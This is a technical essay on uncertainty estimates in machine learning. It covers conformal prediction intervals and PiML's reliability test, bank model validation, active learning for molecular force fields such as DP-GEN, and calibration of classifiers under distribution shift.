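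Quantile regression predicts the limits of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, one model estimates the 5th percentile of the outcome for each input and another estimates the 95th. Both are trained with an asymmetric penalty called the pinball loss. For the 95th percentile, it penalizes underestimating by one bike 19 times as heavily as overestimating by one, which pushes the estimate up until only about one outcome in twenty exceeds it.

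These limits have no guarantee on their own, so *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) adds a calibration step. The score is how far the true value falls outside the limits, and it is negative for a value inside them. If the limits for some hour are 120 and 310 and q is 15, the final interval is 105 to 325. A negative q would shrink the interval.

PiML's widths appear to come from this second family. Sudjianto and Zhang list conformal prediction with quantile regression among the usual ways of evaluating reliability. According to PiML's *Scored Test*, the toolbox can also run the test without the model, from a table of inputs, true values and predictions. The variation in width must then come from a helper that PiML fits during the test, most likely a quantile regression of the errors.

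### The bike-rental run

PiML's worked example, *Reliability*, drops the year, month and temperature columns and trains a model called XGB2 on the rest. XGB2 adds up many small decision trees, each with at most two yes-or-no tests in a row. It can learn that rain matters more at some hours than at others, but cannot learn patterns that need three inputs at once. With α = 0.1, the intervals had a coverage of 0.9014, against a target of 0.90, and an average width of 0.2231.

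The coverage figure is almost no evidence about the model, because the theorem nearly guarantees a value close to 0.90. The excess of 0.0014 could be due to chance even if the test used all 17,400 hours. Coverage of 0.80 would have suggested a mistake in the code or a difference between the test data and the calibration data.

The width is more informative, but we have to infer its scale. Bike counts are whole numbers, so PiML must have rescaled them. If it set the quietest hour to 0 and the busiest to 1, the average interval spans 22% of that range. That is too wide for planning how many bikes to put at a station, so it is worth asking where the width comes from.

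PiML answers it by sorting the inputs into a reliable and an unreliable group, with a default threshold of 1.1. Since the average width is only 0.2231, the threshold makes sense as a multiple of the average, which would put the cut-off at about 0.245. For each feature, meaning each input variable, the toolbox then compares its histogram in the two groups. The default measure is the population stability index (PSI), the same index that banks use to compare this month's applicants with last year's. If a share uᵢ of the unreliable cases and a share rᵢ of the reliable cases fall in bin i of the histogram, then

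PSI = Σ (uᵢ − rᵢ) · ln(uᵢ / rᵢ).

Suppose rush hours make up 60% of the unreliable group and 20% of the reliable one. The index for time of day, with two bins, is 0.4 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.72. If humid hours make up 50% of one group and 45% of the other, the index for humidity is only 0.01. Time of day would rank far above humidity in distinguishing the unreliable hours from the reliable ones.

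The index differs from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, although Sudjianto and Zhang treat them as two names for the same measure. Both are zero when the histograms match, but only the divergence has an upper limit, so a threshold for one does not apply to the other. PiML also offers the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to produce the other.

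A ranking of single features can miss combinations. If the intervals are wide on working-day mornings and weekend afternoons, the share of weekend hours may be the same in the wide-interval and narrow-interval groups. The type of day would then get an index near zero even though it strongly affects the width. The ranking also describes only the widths, so if the helper model's estimates of where the errors are large are wrong, the top features will explain those wrong estimates.

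The last plot in PiML's example divides the hours of the day into ten bins and shows the interval width for each, with the same threshold of 1.1. It shows which parts of the day have unusually wide intervals, but not why. Wide intervals in the morning rush might come from commuters who decide at the last minute whether to cycle, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or from something the model has failed to learn.

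The missing columns show how hard this is to judge. If ridership grew from one year to the next, so did the typical count for a Tuesday morning, and that difference becomes noise in a model trained without the year. Training on thousands more hours of data without the year would not narrow the interval much, but restoring that one column might. An analyst can check by adding the year back, rerunning the test and comparing the widths.

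The coverage of 0.9014 also may not hold on future data. PiML splits the data at random by default, which makes the calibration and test hours exchangeable; they come from the same months and even the same days. If ridership is growing, next summer's hours are not exchangeable with them, and *Conformal prediction* (2024) warns that the basic method cannot be used for time series without modification. Calibrating on older data and measuring coverage on newer data would better approximate deployment. Sudjianto and Zhang likewise recommend checking a model's performance on separate time periods.

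### Wide intervals and misplaced confidence

A wide interval shows that the prediction is imprecise. This is a weakness in the model, but users can see it and allow for it. A bank unsure how much a borrower could repay can lend less. A narrow interval that misses the true value three times in ten is worse for the bank, because nothing about the interval looks suspicious.

The average coverage in PiML's table cannot reveal such a group, just as the 90% average in the made-up example hid the shortfall in busy hours. Statisticians call the average figure marginal coverage and the coverage at one particular input conditional coverage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, write the stronger requirement as

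P(interval contains Y | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

No method can guarantee this from a finite amount of data without assumptions about how inputs and outcomes are related. An exact combination of temperature, humidity and wind speed may never have occurred before, and if the outcome there could be anything at all, only an infinitely wide interval is certain to contain it. Researchers therefore try to come close. *Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2025), for instance, refines the quantile regression to reduce the average squared gap between conditional coverage and the target.

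Sparse data can lead to wide intervals or misleadingly narrow ones. A quantile model trained on only four harbour pilots has little basis for estimating how much harbour pilots vary. It may give them wide intervals, or the narrow ones it learned for a larger group with similar incomes. An analyst who looks only for wide intervals will miss the pilots in the second case.

### Searching for groups with wide intervals

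PiML's comparison starts from a threshold and looks at one feature at a time. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining*, search directly for groups that simple conditions can describe. They train a neural network, calibrate it, and record the width of the interval for every test case. When the outcome is a category, they record the size of the prediction set, which is the number of categories the method cannot rule out at the chosen confidence. A search program then tries descriptions with at most two conditions, such as "income above this and age above that", and ranks the groups by how far their average width or set size is from the average for the whole dataset.

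They ran the search on seven public datasets. The table shows the most uncertain group in five of them.

| Dataset | Average width or set size | Most uncertain group | Average in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 279,401 | High median income, old housing | 396,603 |
| Intensive-care patients | 319 | High blood urea nitrogen, low albumin | 433 |
| Forest cover types | 1.09 | Far from past fire points, bright in mid-afternoon | 1.88 |
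| Popularity of news articles | 8.38 | Almost entirely about one topic | 10.0 |
| White wine quality | 2.47 | High sulphates, high total sulphur dioxide | 5.0 |

A validator can use the house-price result. Intervals for rich districts with old houses were 42% wider than average, plausibly because old houses in rich districts differ from each other more than the eight inputs can express. The model's owner could look for an input on renovation or plot size. A doctor would likewise recognize high urea nitrogen with low albumin as describing a seriously ill patient.

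A prediction set can have perfect coverage and still be too wide to be useful. In the worst group of news articles, the set contained all ten possible labels, so it was certain to include the right one but didn't help the editor identify it.

Some of the groups the search found are redundant, and others may be very small. The three most uncertain groups of news articles all cover the same topic and have the same score, differing only in their second condition. One of those conditions is that the absolute sentiment of the title is at most 1, which is true of every title, so the search had listed one group three times. Among the wines, the three worst groups had average set sizes of exactly 5, 4 and 4, which would be unsurprising if each group held only a few wines.

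### Searching for groups with too little coverage

Finding misplaced confidence requires labels, because it means checking which intervals missed the true value. The usual method is to bin the data by feature and measure coverage in each cell, but adding features soon leaves too little data per cell. Five features with ten bins each make 100,000 cells, several times the number of hours in the bike-rental data.

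Zhou and colleagues replace the bins with a classifier. They build the intervals on half of the data. For each case in the other half, they record whether the interval contained the true value, and they train the classifier to predict this from the inputs. After a calibration step, the classifier's output for an input estimates the conditional coverage there. They repeat the procedure on five random divisions of the data and average the results.

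Their Conditional Validity Index is the average distance between estimated coverage and the target. It splits into undercoverage, which is dangerous, and overcoverage, which is wasteful. In the example of quiet and busy hours, coverage is 80% for half the cases and 100% for the other half. The index is therefore 0.10, with 0.05 from each part, even though marginal coverage is exactly 90%.

The paper also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, conditional coverage at each input approaches a fixed value as the data grow, and that this value need not be the target. For instance, a straight line with a fixed margin will always undercover the same stretch of a curve. More data can therefore help locate weak regions more precisely without improving coverage there.

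In experiments on synthetic and real data, Zhou and colleagues found that their estimates identified local failures, and that choosing among conformal methods by the index consistently led to better conditional coverage. The index counts deviations in both directions. Even if coverage really is 90% everywhere, the classifier's estimates will scatter around 90%, so their average distance from it will be above zero. A validator should therefore compare the index with its value for intervals known to be sound, rather than treat every positive value as a fault.

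### False finds in small groups

Searches of this kind cover so many groups that some will look bad by luck. If the intervals have a true coverage of 90% for every input, the chance that six or more miss in a group of 20 cases, giving an observed coverage of 70% or less, is about 1.1%. Such a result would be decent evidence of poor coverage if the analyst had picked the group beforehand.

With eight features and ten possible conditions on each, a search can test 2,800 descriptions that combine conditions on two features. If each description picked out 20 cases, the analyst should expect about 31 groups with observed coverage of 70% or less by chance alone. Many of these groups would overlap, and the analyst could mistake a cluster of similar descriptions for confirmation. In groups of 200 cases, coverage that low would almost never occur by chance.

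Du and colleagues guard against this by requiring each group to contain a minimum percentage of the dataset. The danger is somewhat smaller for their kind of search than for a search for undercoverage, which counts hits and misses that depend partly on chance. Once the model and q are fixed, an interval's width depends only on the input, so random variation in the outcomes can't affect it. The average width over a few unusual inputs can still be unrepresentative.

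A minimum size can exclude weak regions, because the groups for which a model has too little data are often small. It is safer to search on one part of the labelled data and measure the top few groups again on a part not used in the search. With 100 fresh cases in a group, an observed coverage of 70% would be almost impossible if the true figure were 90%. Du and colleagues report the widths of their groups on the same test records they searched, so some of the most extreme figures in the table would probably shrink on new data.

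### What bank guidance asks for

US banks carry out such tests under supervisory guidance. The long-standing text is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency adopted as OCC Bulletin 2011-12. It traces model risk to basic errors in a model and to misuse of a sound one, especially in conditions it was not designed for. A weak region is relevant to both. For example, a model that works for salaried borrowers is misused when the bank applies it to people with irregular incomes.

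Sudjianto and Zhang, writing from experience of managing model risk under SR 11-7, divide validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns whether the data, inputs and design suit the purpose.
- **Outcome analysis** compares predictions with what happened. Their reliability test belongs here, along with the search for segments where errors are large.
- **Ongoing monitoring** continues after deployment and is meant to detect a decline early enough to act on it.

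According to the guidance, developers and users may be best placed to do some of the validation. The two authors add that independent reviewers should always examine that work critically, and they recommend matching the depth of the checks to the model's risk. The revised guidance of April 2026 still includes outcomes analysis.

Sudjianto and Zhang suggest several repairs for a weak segment. If the model is too simple there, the bank can add terms for the combined effect of two inputs, such as income and employment history, or build a separate model for the segment. If the model fits quirks of a small group, the bank can restrict its complexity. Where data are poor, the bank can improve their quality, and modelers in some fields can also collect more of the kind that is missing. Until the repair is done, loan officers can approve fewer or smaller loans in the segment.

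Interval width is better suited to bank models that predict amounts, such as the loss on a loan after default, than to models that predict default itself. Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a range between "repays" and "defaults" has no useful width. For default models, PiML reports the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) and a diagram that compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

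Sudjianto and Zhang advise the bank to focus its monitoring on shifts in the inputs that most affect the model's predictions. A bank could also track the average interval width, since a rise would show that it is getting more of the kinds of applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Like other measures of uncertainty from a fixed model, the interval width does not respond to pure concept drift. The bank can easily repair the intervals afterwards by keeping the model and computing a new q from recent cases. But those cases need known outcomes, and the bank knows its loss on a defaulted loan only after it has recovered what it can.

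## Molecular simulation: choosing which training data to add

A validator who has found a weak region can often repair the model by adding training data there. Labels cost money, so in active learning, a program uses the model's uncertainty to choose which inputs to label. The model trains, the program scores a large pool of unlabelled inputs, a person or a slow calculation labels the selected ones, and the model trains again. The simplest form, uncertainty sampling, selects the inputs with the highest uncertainty. It suits problems where inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive, such as simulating how atoms move.

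A molecular dynamics simulation needs the force on every atom at each small time step. Physicists can calculate these forces with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, but *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026) reports that this usually takes 10 to 1,000 processor-hours for a single arrangement of atoms, or configuration. A machine-learned force field is a model, usually a neural network, trained on DFT results to predict the forces with far less computation. It is accurate for configurations like those in its training data, but it can be badly wrong elsewhere without any warning. Active learning is used here to find the configurations that are worth calculating with DFT.

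### One round of DP-GEN

DP-GEN (Deep Potential Generator) is a well-known program for this. *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, and *DP-GEN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) released it as open-source software and demonstrated it on copper. Each round has five steps.

1. Train four networks of the same design on the same DFT results, starting from different random parameters.
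2. Run hundreds or thousands of simulations with the current force field, and record the configuration every 0.02 picoseconds.
3. For each recorded configuration, compare the forces that the four networks predict for every atom, and keep the largest disagreement.
4. Take the configurations whose disagreement lies between a lower and an upper threshold, draw some of them at random, and calculate their energies and forces with DFT.
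5. Add the results to the training data, retrain, and begin the next round with longer simulations or new conditions.

The measure of disagreement is

ε = maxᵢ √( (1/M) · [‖Fᵢ,₁ − F̄ᵢ‖² + … + ‖Fᵢ,M − F̄ᵢ‖²] ),

where Fᵢ,ₘ is the force that network m predicts for atom i, F̄ᵢ is the average over the M networks, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The square root is the standard deviation of the predicted force on one atom, and ε is the largest such value in the configuration.

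Suppose the networks predict forces of 0.95, 1.00, 1.10 and 1.15 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å) on one atom, all in the same direction. The standard deviation is about 0.08, which is between the copper thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20, so this atom alone makes the configuration a candidate for DFT. If each of the other 31 atoms had a standard deviation of 0.01, the average would be only 0.012, and a rule based on the average would treat the configuration as familiar. The 2018 paper found that the maximum is a better indicator of such local failures than the average. It also found forces more useful than energies, because the energy is a single number for the whole configuration and can hide a failure at one atom.

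The networks already agree on configurations below the lower threshold, so a DFT calculation would probably add little. The upper threshold excludes the configurations on which the networks disagree most. Zhang and colleagues explain that these are probably unphysical, for instance because two atoms are far too close together. They arise mostly in the first few rounds, when a poor force field drives the simulation into arrangements that real atoms would not adopt. A better force field would not produce them in an equilibrium simulation, so labelling them would waste processor time on cases that never arise in use. If an excluded region does matter, later rounds can return to it once training on nearby configurations has reduced the disagreement.

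### The copper run

The copper run had 48 rounds and covered temperatures from 50 K to nearly twice the melting point and, for solid blocks of crystal, pressures up to 50,000 bar. The last 16 rounds simulated crystals with exposed surfaces. In all, the simulations produced 25 million configurations, and DP-GEN sent 7,646 of them, or 0.03%, to DFT. The share that fell between the thresholds changed sharply from round to round.

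| Conditions | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks, 50–543 K | 8.29% | 0.00% |
| Solid blocks, 678–1,221 K | 5.45% | 0.01% or less |
| Solid blocks, 1,357–1,900 K | 2.96% | 0.01% or less |
| Solid blocks, 2,036–2,579 K | 0.06% | 0.08% or less |
| Surfaces, 50–543 K | 53.97% | 0.16% or less |
| Surfaces, 678–2,579 K | 0.01% | 0.24% or less |

Disagreement was usually high when the run entered new conditions, and one round of labels nearly eliminated it. Surfaces stand out because an atom there has no neighbours on one side, and the networks had until then trained only on atoms with neighbours all around. Epistemic uncertainty should rise where data are missing and fall once they are added, as the disagreement did here.

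Zhang and colleagues then compared the finished force field with DFT and with an older, hand-designed force field on properties that matter to materials scientists. The table lists five of these properties, with the standard deviation among four networks.

| Property of copper | DFT | DP-GEN | Spread of the networks | Older force field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to remove an atom (eV) | 1.020 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.105 |
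| Energy to insert an atom, octahedral site (eV) | 3.616 | 3.472 | 0.006 | 3.136 |
| Energy to insert an atom, tetrahedral site (eV) | 3.999 | 4.149 | 0.007 | 4.604 |
| Shear stiffness C₄₄ (GPa) | 81.59 | 75.7 | 0.3 | 77.59 |
| Stacking-fault energy (mJ/m²) | 38.08 | 36 | 2 | 72.7 |

DP-GEN came closer to DFT than the older force field on all of these except shear stiffness. It also did well on three crystal structures the run never explored. But DP-GEN's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its DFT labels. For the energy to remove an atom, it reproduces DFT's value of 1.02 eV rather than the experimental value of 1.29 eV.

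The spread of the networks' predictions is a poor guide to the size of these errors. For both inserted atoms and for shear stiffness, the predictions differ from DFT by about twenty times the spread, so the networks share most of the error. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2018 that networks can agree and all be wrong, although strong disagreement does indicate a poor prediction.

The figure of 0.03% also makes the saving look larger than it is. Nobody would have run all 25 million DFT calculations, which would take 250 million processor-hours at 10 hours each, because configurations recorded 0.02 picoseconds apart are often nearly the same. The figure of 0.0044% for the earlier run on aluminium, magnesium and their alloys, which labelled roughly 29,000 of the 650 million or so configurations it explored, overstates the saving in the same way. A fairer comparison would be with a force field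 trained on 7,646 randomly chosen configurations, but the copper study did not include one.

### Whether disagreement tracks the force error

DP-GEN works only if disagreement is higher where the forces are more wrong. Recent tests of this give very different answers.

The most favourable result comes from large pretrained force fields, which cover most of the periodic table. Training several copies of such a model is too expensive for most groups, so *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines eleven existing models with different designs, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On a test set of more than a million inorganic configurations, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and the force error was 0.87. On other datasets it was 0.82 for a mixed group of materials, 0.88 for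 inorganic compounds and 0.92 for metals and their alloys, but it was lower for carbon. For one four-metal alloy, discarding fewer than 5% of the configurations cut the force error from 10 eV/Å to below 0.1 eV/Å.

Liu and colleagues also used the measure to reduce the number of DFT labels needed to train a small, fast force field for tungsten. They used a pretrained model's predictions as labels where disagreement was low and ran DFT only where it was high. The resulting force field was about as accurate as one trained entirely on DFT, and it used 4% of the DFT labels.

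An ensemble takes less compute when its members are output layers added to one shared pretrained network. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) found that disagreement among these layers tracked the force error on individual atoms well, though the error was occasionally high where uncertainty was low.

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, got a much weaker result. They trained four networks of the same design on the same data and tested them on 3.76 million new molecules. The rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and the error in each molecule's energy was only 0.229. They also labelled the half of the molecules with the most disagreement as unreliable. This classified 57.6% of all the molecules correctly, whereas labelling every prediction reliable would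 have classified 60% correctly. A small classifier trained on known errors, using the network's internal representation of each atom, reached 71.6%.

Several differences could explain the gap. Mehdi and colleagues measured energy errors, which DP-GEN's developers had already found harder to detect. Their networks shared a design and a training set, so they probably shared mistakes, while the eleven pretrained models had less in common. The errors in Liu and colleagues' datasets also span many orders of magnitude. Separating very bad predictions from good ones is easier than ranking fairly good ones, and DP-GEN mostly requires the former.

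According to Mehdi and colleagues, *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that, far from the training data, an ensemble's uncertainty can level off or even fall while the errors grow. If a configuration's uncertainty fell below DP-GEN's lower threshold, DP-GEN would never send it to DFT.

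The choice of threshold is another weak point. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that some studies select configurations at a force uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.4 eV/Å and others at 1 to 2 eV/Å. A fixed threshold also treats large and small systems differently, because the highest uncertainty among many atoms tends to exceed the highest among few. If one atom in a thousand exceeds the threshold, a 32-atom configuration has about a 3% chance of containing one, and a 1,000-atom configuration about 63%. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect in simulations. In a nickel-aluminium crystal, the maximum uncertainty rose with system size until large perfect crystals scored as high as small ones with a missing atom.

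### Selection against random choice

A good ranking of errors is only a means to an end, which is a better model for the same number of labels. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than seventy studies and report several direct comparisons with simpler ways of choosing:

- **Silicon.** Networks trained on the 5% of the data with the highest ensemble uncertainty had an energy error of 8.3 meV per atom on unfamiliar structures, compared with 10.6 for a random 5%. Fine-tuning a pretrained force field reduced the error to 3.9, a larger gain than selection gave.
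- **Chemical reactions.** Uncertainty computed from the internal features of a pretrained network reached a target energy error in 38% fewer rounds than random selection, and a target force error in 28% fewer. Ensemble disagreement did worse in this test, and its correlation with the true error was weak and unstable.
- **Lithium.** A rule that called DFT only when a configuration lay outside the range of the training data needed about 50 extra calculations, and no simulation failed. Calling DFT at fixed intervals took 1,500 extra calculations, and simulations still failed.

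Chepkasov and colleagues also report at least one case in which random selection did better. They attribute such failures to rules that look only for informative configurations and end up choosing extreme or distorted ones. Ensemble disagreement is not always as weak as in the reaction test. For crystal defects, disagreement among six pretrained force fields had rank correlations of 0.88 with energy error and 0.70 with force error. Overall, the evidence favours selection rules over random selection, but it comes from separate studies with different materials and rules. *Active Learning Strategies* notes that the field lacks broad benchmarks that compare selection strategies across many materials.

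Selected data also over-represent unusual configurations, so a test set drawn from them does not measure the force field's accuracy in ordinary use. Developers therefore need a separate test set that represents the intended simulations.

### Questions that a model could not learn

Active learning failed much more thoroughly in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets. They first trained each model on part of a labelled dataset, hid the remaining answers, and revealed them in batches as the method selected questions. Some methods picked the questions for which the model's predictions had the lowest confidence, the highest entropy, or the most disagreement between dropout passes.

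The methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. Starting with more labelled data helped them a little, but not enough to beat random selection. On VQA-2, the standard dataset for this task, a model already trained on 200,000 questions gained only 2% in accuracy from the next 200,000, which suggested a problem with the questions themselves.

Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the questions and tracked the probability it gave to the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability started low and stayed low. They examined a random sample of these hard questions, and every one belonged to a recognizable group. Some required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol, or several steps of reasoning. Still others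 had no single right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

Selection by uncertainty picked these questions early and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran low. Random selection took hard and easy questions in proportion to their numbers, so the model got more questions it could learn from. Selecting by disagreement between dropout passes, the supposedly epistemic term of the entropy split, did not solve the problem because it favored the same hard questions.

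When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest half of the questions from the pool, the selection methods became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and a tenth less still. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused the failure, but developers could not use this remedy, because finding the questions to remove required the answers to every question in the pool, which active learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

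### When a new label helps

The force fields and the question-answering models differ in three respects that decide whether a new label is useful.

The uncertainty has to be epistemic, meaning that more data of this kind would reduce it. Copper surfaces met this condition, as the drop from 54% to 0.16% after one round shows. A question about text on a car did not, because the models of 2021 couldn't read the text and more examples didn't teach them to. The same label could be valuable for a model that reads well.

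The label also has to be reliable. DFT labels contain very little noise, because repeating a calculation with the same configuration and settings gives practically the same forces. By contrast, people asked to name an object on a shelf of five may name different ones. That uncertainty is aleatoric, so collecting more answers would show how they vary but would not tell the model which one to give.

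Finally, the region has to matter when the model is used. DP-GEN's users choose the temperatures, pressures and crystal structures that the simulations explore, and the upper threshold removes most physically unrealistic configurations. A rule that picks the inputs with the lowest confidence has no upper threshold, so it selects the least useful inputs first.

Meeting all three conditions still does not guarantee an improvement. Lortaraprasert and colleagues checked the most uncertain atoms in their large perfect crystals and confirmed that these had unfamiliar surroundings and high force errors. But adding 500-atom perfect crystals to the training data hardly changed the largest disagreement. Adding smaller crystals with a missing atom reduced the largest disagreement for that kind of defect by about a hundred times as much. The researchers suggest that the usual training objective is responsible,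 because it averages the error over all atoms. A few odd atoms among 500 contribute so little to the average that the network can keep making large errors on them.

### Risk Advisor's attempt to separate the causes

Knowing beforehand which uncertain inputs more data can help would reduce the number of labels needed. Lahoti and colleagues built Risk Advisor to estimate this for any existing classifier without access to its internals. It trains ten more models, each made of many small decision trees, to predict which of the classifier's training inputs the classifier gets wrong. Risk Advisor then derives three scores from their predictions.

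- **Model limits:** the average predicted probability of an error. If the classifier draws a straight boundary through a curved pattern, it makes its errors in predictable places, and the ten models can learn where.
- **Noise:** the mean entropy of the ten predictions. Where right and wrong answers are mixed together, each of the ten models remains undecided.
- **Missing data:** the disagreement among the ten. Far from the training inputs they have nothing to learn from, so their predictions diverge.

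The sum of the three is an overall risk score. The last two are the terms of the entropy split, computed for whether the classifier is wrong instead of for the original task.

Lahoti and colleagues tested each of the three scores on an artificial dataset with one known fault: a straight-line classifier fitted to two concentric circles, a cluster of points left out of the training data, or noise that blurred the boundary between two classes. In each case, the matching score was high where the errors were. But they showed only the matching score for each fault, so it is unclear whether the other two stayed low. The first score should also rise with noise, since a classifier makes many errors wherever the classes overlap. The method also learns from the classifier's errors on its training data, and a large network that fits that data almost perfectly makes few of them.

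Lahoti and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on heart patients from Cleveland and applied it to patients from Britain, Hungary and Switzerland. They then added labelled cases from a reserve, choosing those with the highest score for missing data, and retrained the classifier. Adding 20% of the reserve raised accuracy on the new patients from 0.6 to 0.9. Choosing cases at random, by the classifier's own confidence or by distance from the training data reached only around 0.7, even with 40% of the reserve. For a classifier trained on white wines and applied to red ones, adding 10% of the reserve raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and no other method matched that with 40%. The gains were smaller for two other classifiers, one trained only on men and the other only on white law students.

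These results show that the score can direct labelling towards a group missing from the training data, but they are weaker evidence that it would beat simpler remedies. Lahoti and colleagues measured accuracy only on the new group, which favours any method that picks members of that group, and they did not compare the score with established active-learning methods. A hospital that already knows its new patients come from Hungary could label some Hungarian cases. The score is more useful when nobody knows which group is missing, but it detected unfamiliar groups inconsistently. In a separate test of whether it ranked unfamiliar cases above familiar ones, it reached 0.81 to 0.91 for red wines but only 0.48 to 0.57 for women when the classifier had trained on men, where 0.5 is chance.

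## Corrupted images: whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls

An uncertainty score that cannot distinguish women from men when the model was trained on men would also fail to detect them if they began to appear after deployment. Monitoring for drift assumes that a model's uncertainty rises as its inputs move away from its training data. Corrupted images are a convenient way to test this, because researchers can add fog, blur or noise to a photograph in measured steps without changing the correct answer.

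The assumption requires uncertainty to rise when accuracy falls, and to rise by the right amount. Suppose a model is right about 95% of clear photographs, and its average confidence, the probability it gives to the class it chooses, is also 95%. In fog, its accuracy falls to 60% and its average confidence to 90%. A monitor that tracks confidence could raise an alarm, because confidence has fallen. But it has fallen by 5 points instead of 35, so a user who trusts it will expect one error in every ten photographs and get four. A dependable fall in confidence is enough for an alarm, but deciding whether the risk of an error justifies a review, or estimating accuracy from confidence, requires a fall of the right size.

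### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what was probably the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They used three kinds of data:

- **Images.** They rotated and shifted handwritten digits. They also applied 16 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to two standard photograph collections: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000.
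- **Text.** A small network learned to sort posts from ten online newsgroups. They then gave it posts from ten other newsgroups, and sentences from an unrelated collection.
- **Advertising.** A network learned from 37 million examples to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement. They replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values, roughly as happens when old categories disappear and new ones arrive.

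The simplest method used a single network's own confidence. The others included Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's probabilities using held-out data. Bayesian methods learned a range of plausible values for each parameter, either throughout the network or only in its last layer.

Besides accuracy, the main measures were the Brier score and the expected calibration error. For a classifier with K classes, the Brier score of one prediction is

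(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its score is 0.14 when the first class is correct and 1.14 when the second is. Lower is better, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes scores 0.90. Some definitions divide the sum by K, but the published tables use the plain sum.

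To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N predictions fall in bin b. Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and 80% of them are right, while another 400 have an average confidence of 60% and 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The ECE can be zero even for a model that gives every case the same probabilities. The Brier score penalizes such a model, so the two measures are best read together.

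The table shows results across all corrupted versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the value that the worst quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Data | Measure | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier score, median | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
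| ImageNet | ECE, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | ECE, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet | Brier score, median | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| Advertising | ECE, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertising | ECE, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |
| Advertising | Brier score, median | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |

As the shift grew, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates declined for every method. On photographs, the ensemble performed best under shift, and its calibration error on badly corrupted ImageNet images was less than half that of temperature scaling. Its advantage was smaller on the advertising data, where it had the best median Brier score but a calibration error no better than a single network's. Temperature scaling did worse on that data than no adjustment.

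These figures mostly concern whether confidence fell by the right amount, but the text experiment shows that it may not fall reliably at all. Most methods gave their highest entropy to the unrelated sentences, but only the ensemble gave consistently higher entropy to posts from unfamiliar newsgroups than to posts from familiar ones. Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on genetic sequences, mixing bacteria from the training data with others that were not in it. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

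### Why calibration did not carry over

A classifier computes a raw score z_k for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a single number T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which class has the highest one. The engineer chooses the T that best fits a set of held-out cases with known answers.

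A two-class model might give some photographs raw scores that are 4 apart. With T = 1, its confidence is 98%. If it is right on only 88% of such photographs, T = 2 corrects the confidence to 88%. In fog, the model might be right on only 60% of photographs with the same gap in scores. The correct T would then be about 10, but the engineer fitted T to clear photographs and has no labelled foggy ones. The fitted T reflects how often the model was right at a given gap in scores on familiar data, and fog has lowered that rate.

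An ensemble's confidence can also fall because its members disagree. They fit the same training data, so they tend to agree on similar inputs, but they may disagree on others. If three networks assign a high probability to "cat" for a foggy picture and two assign a high probability to "dog", the averaged prediction is uncertain, even though no single network has become less confident.

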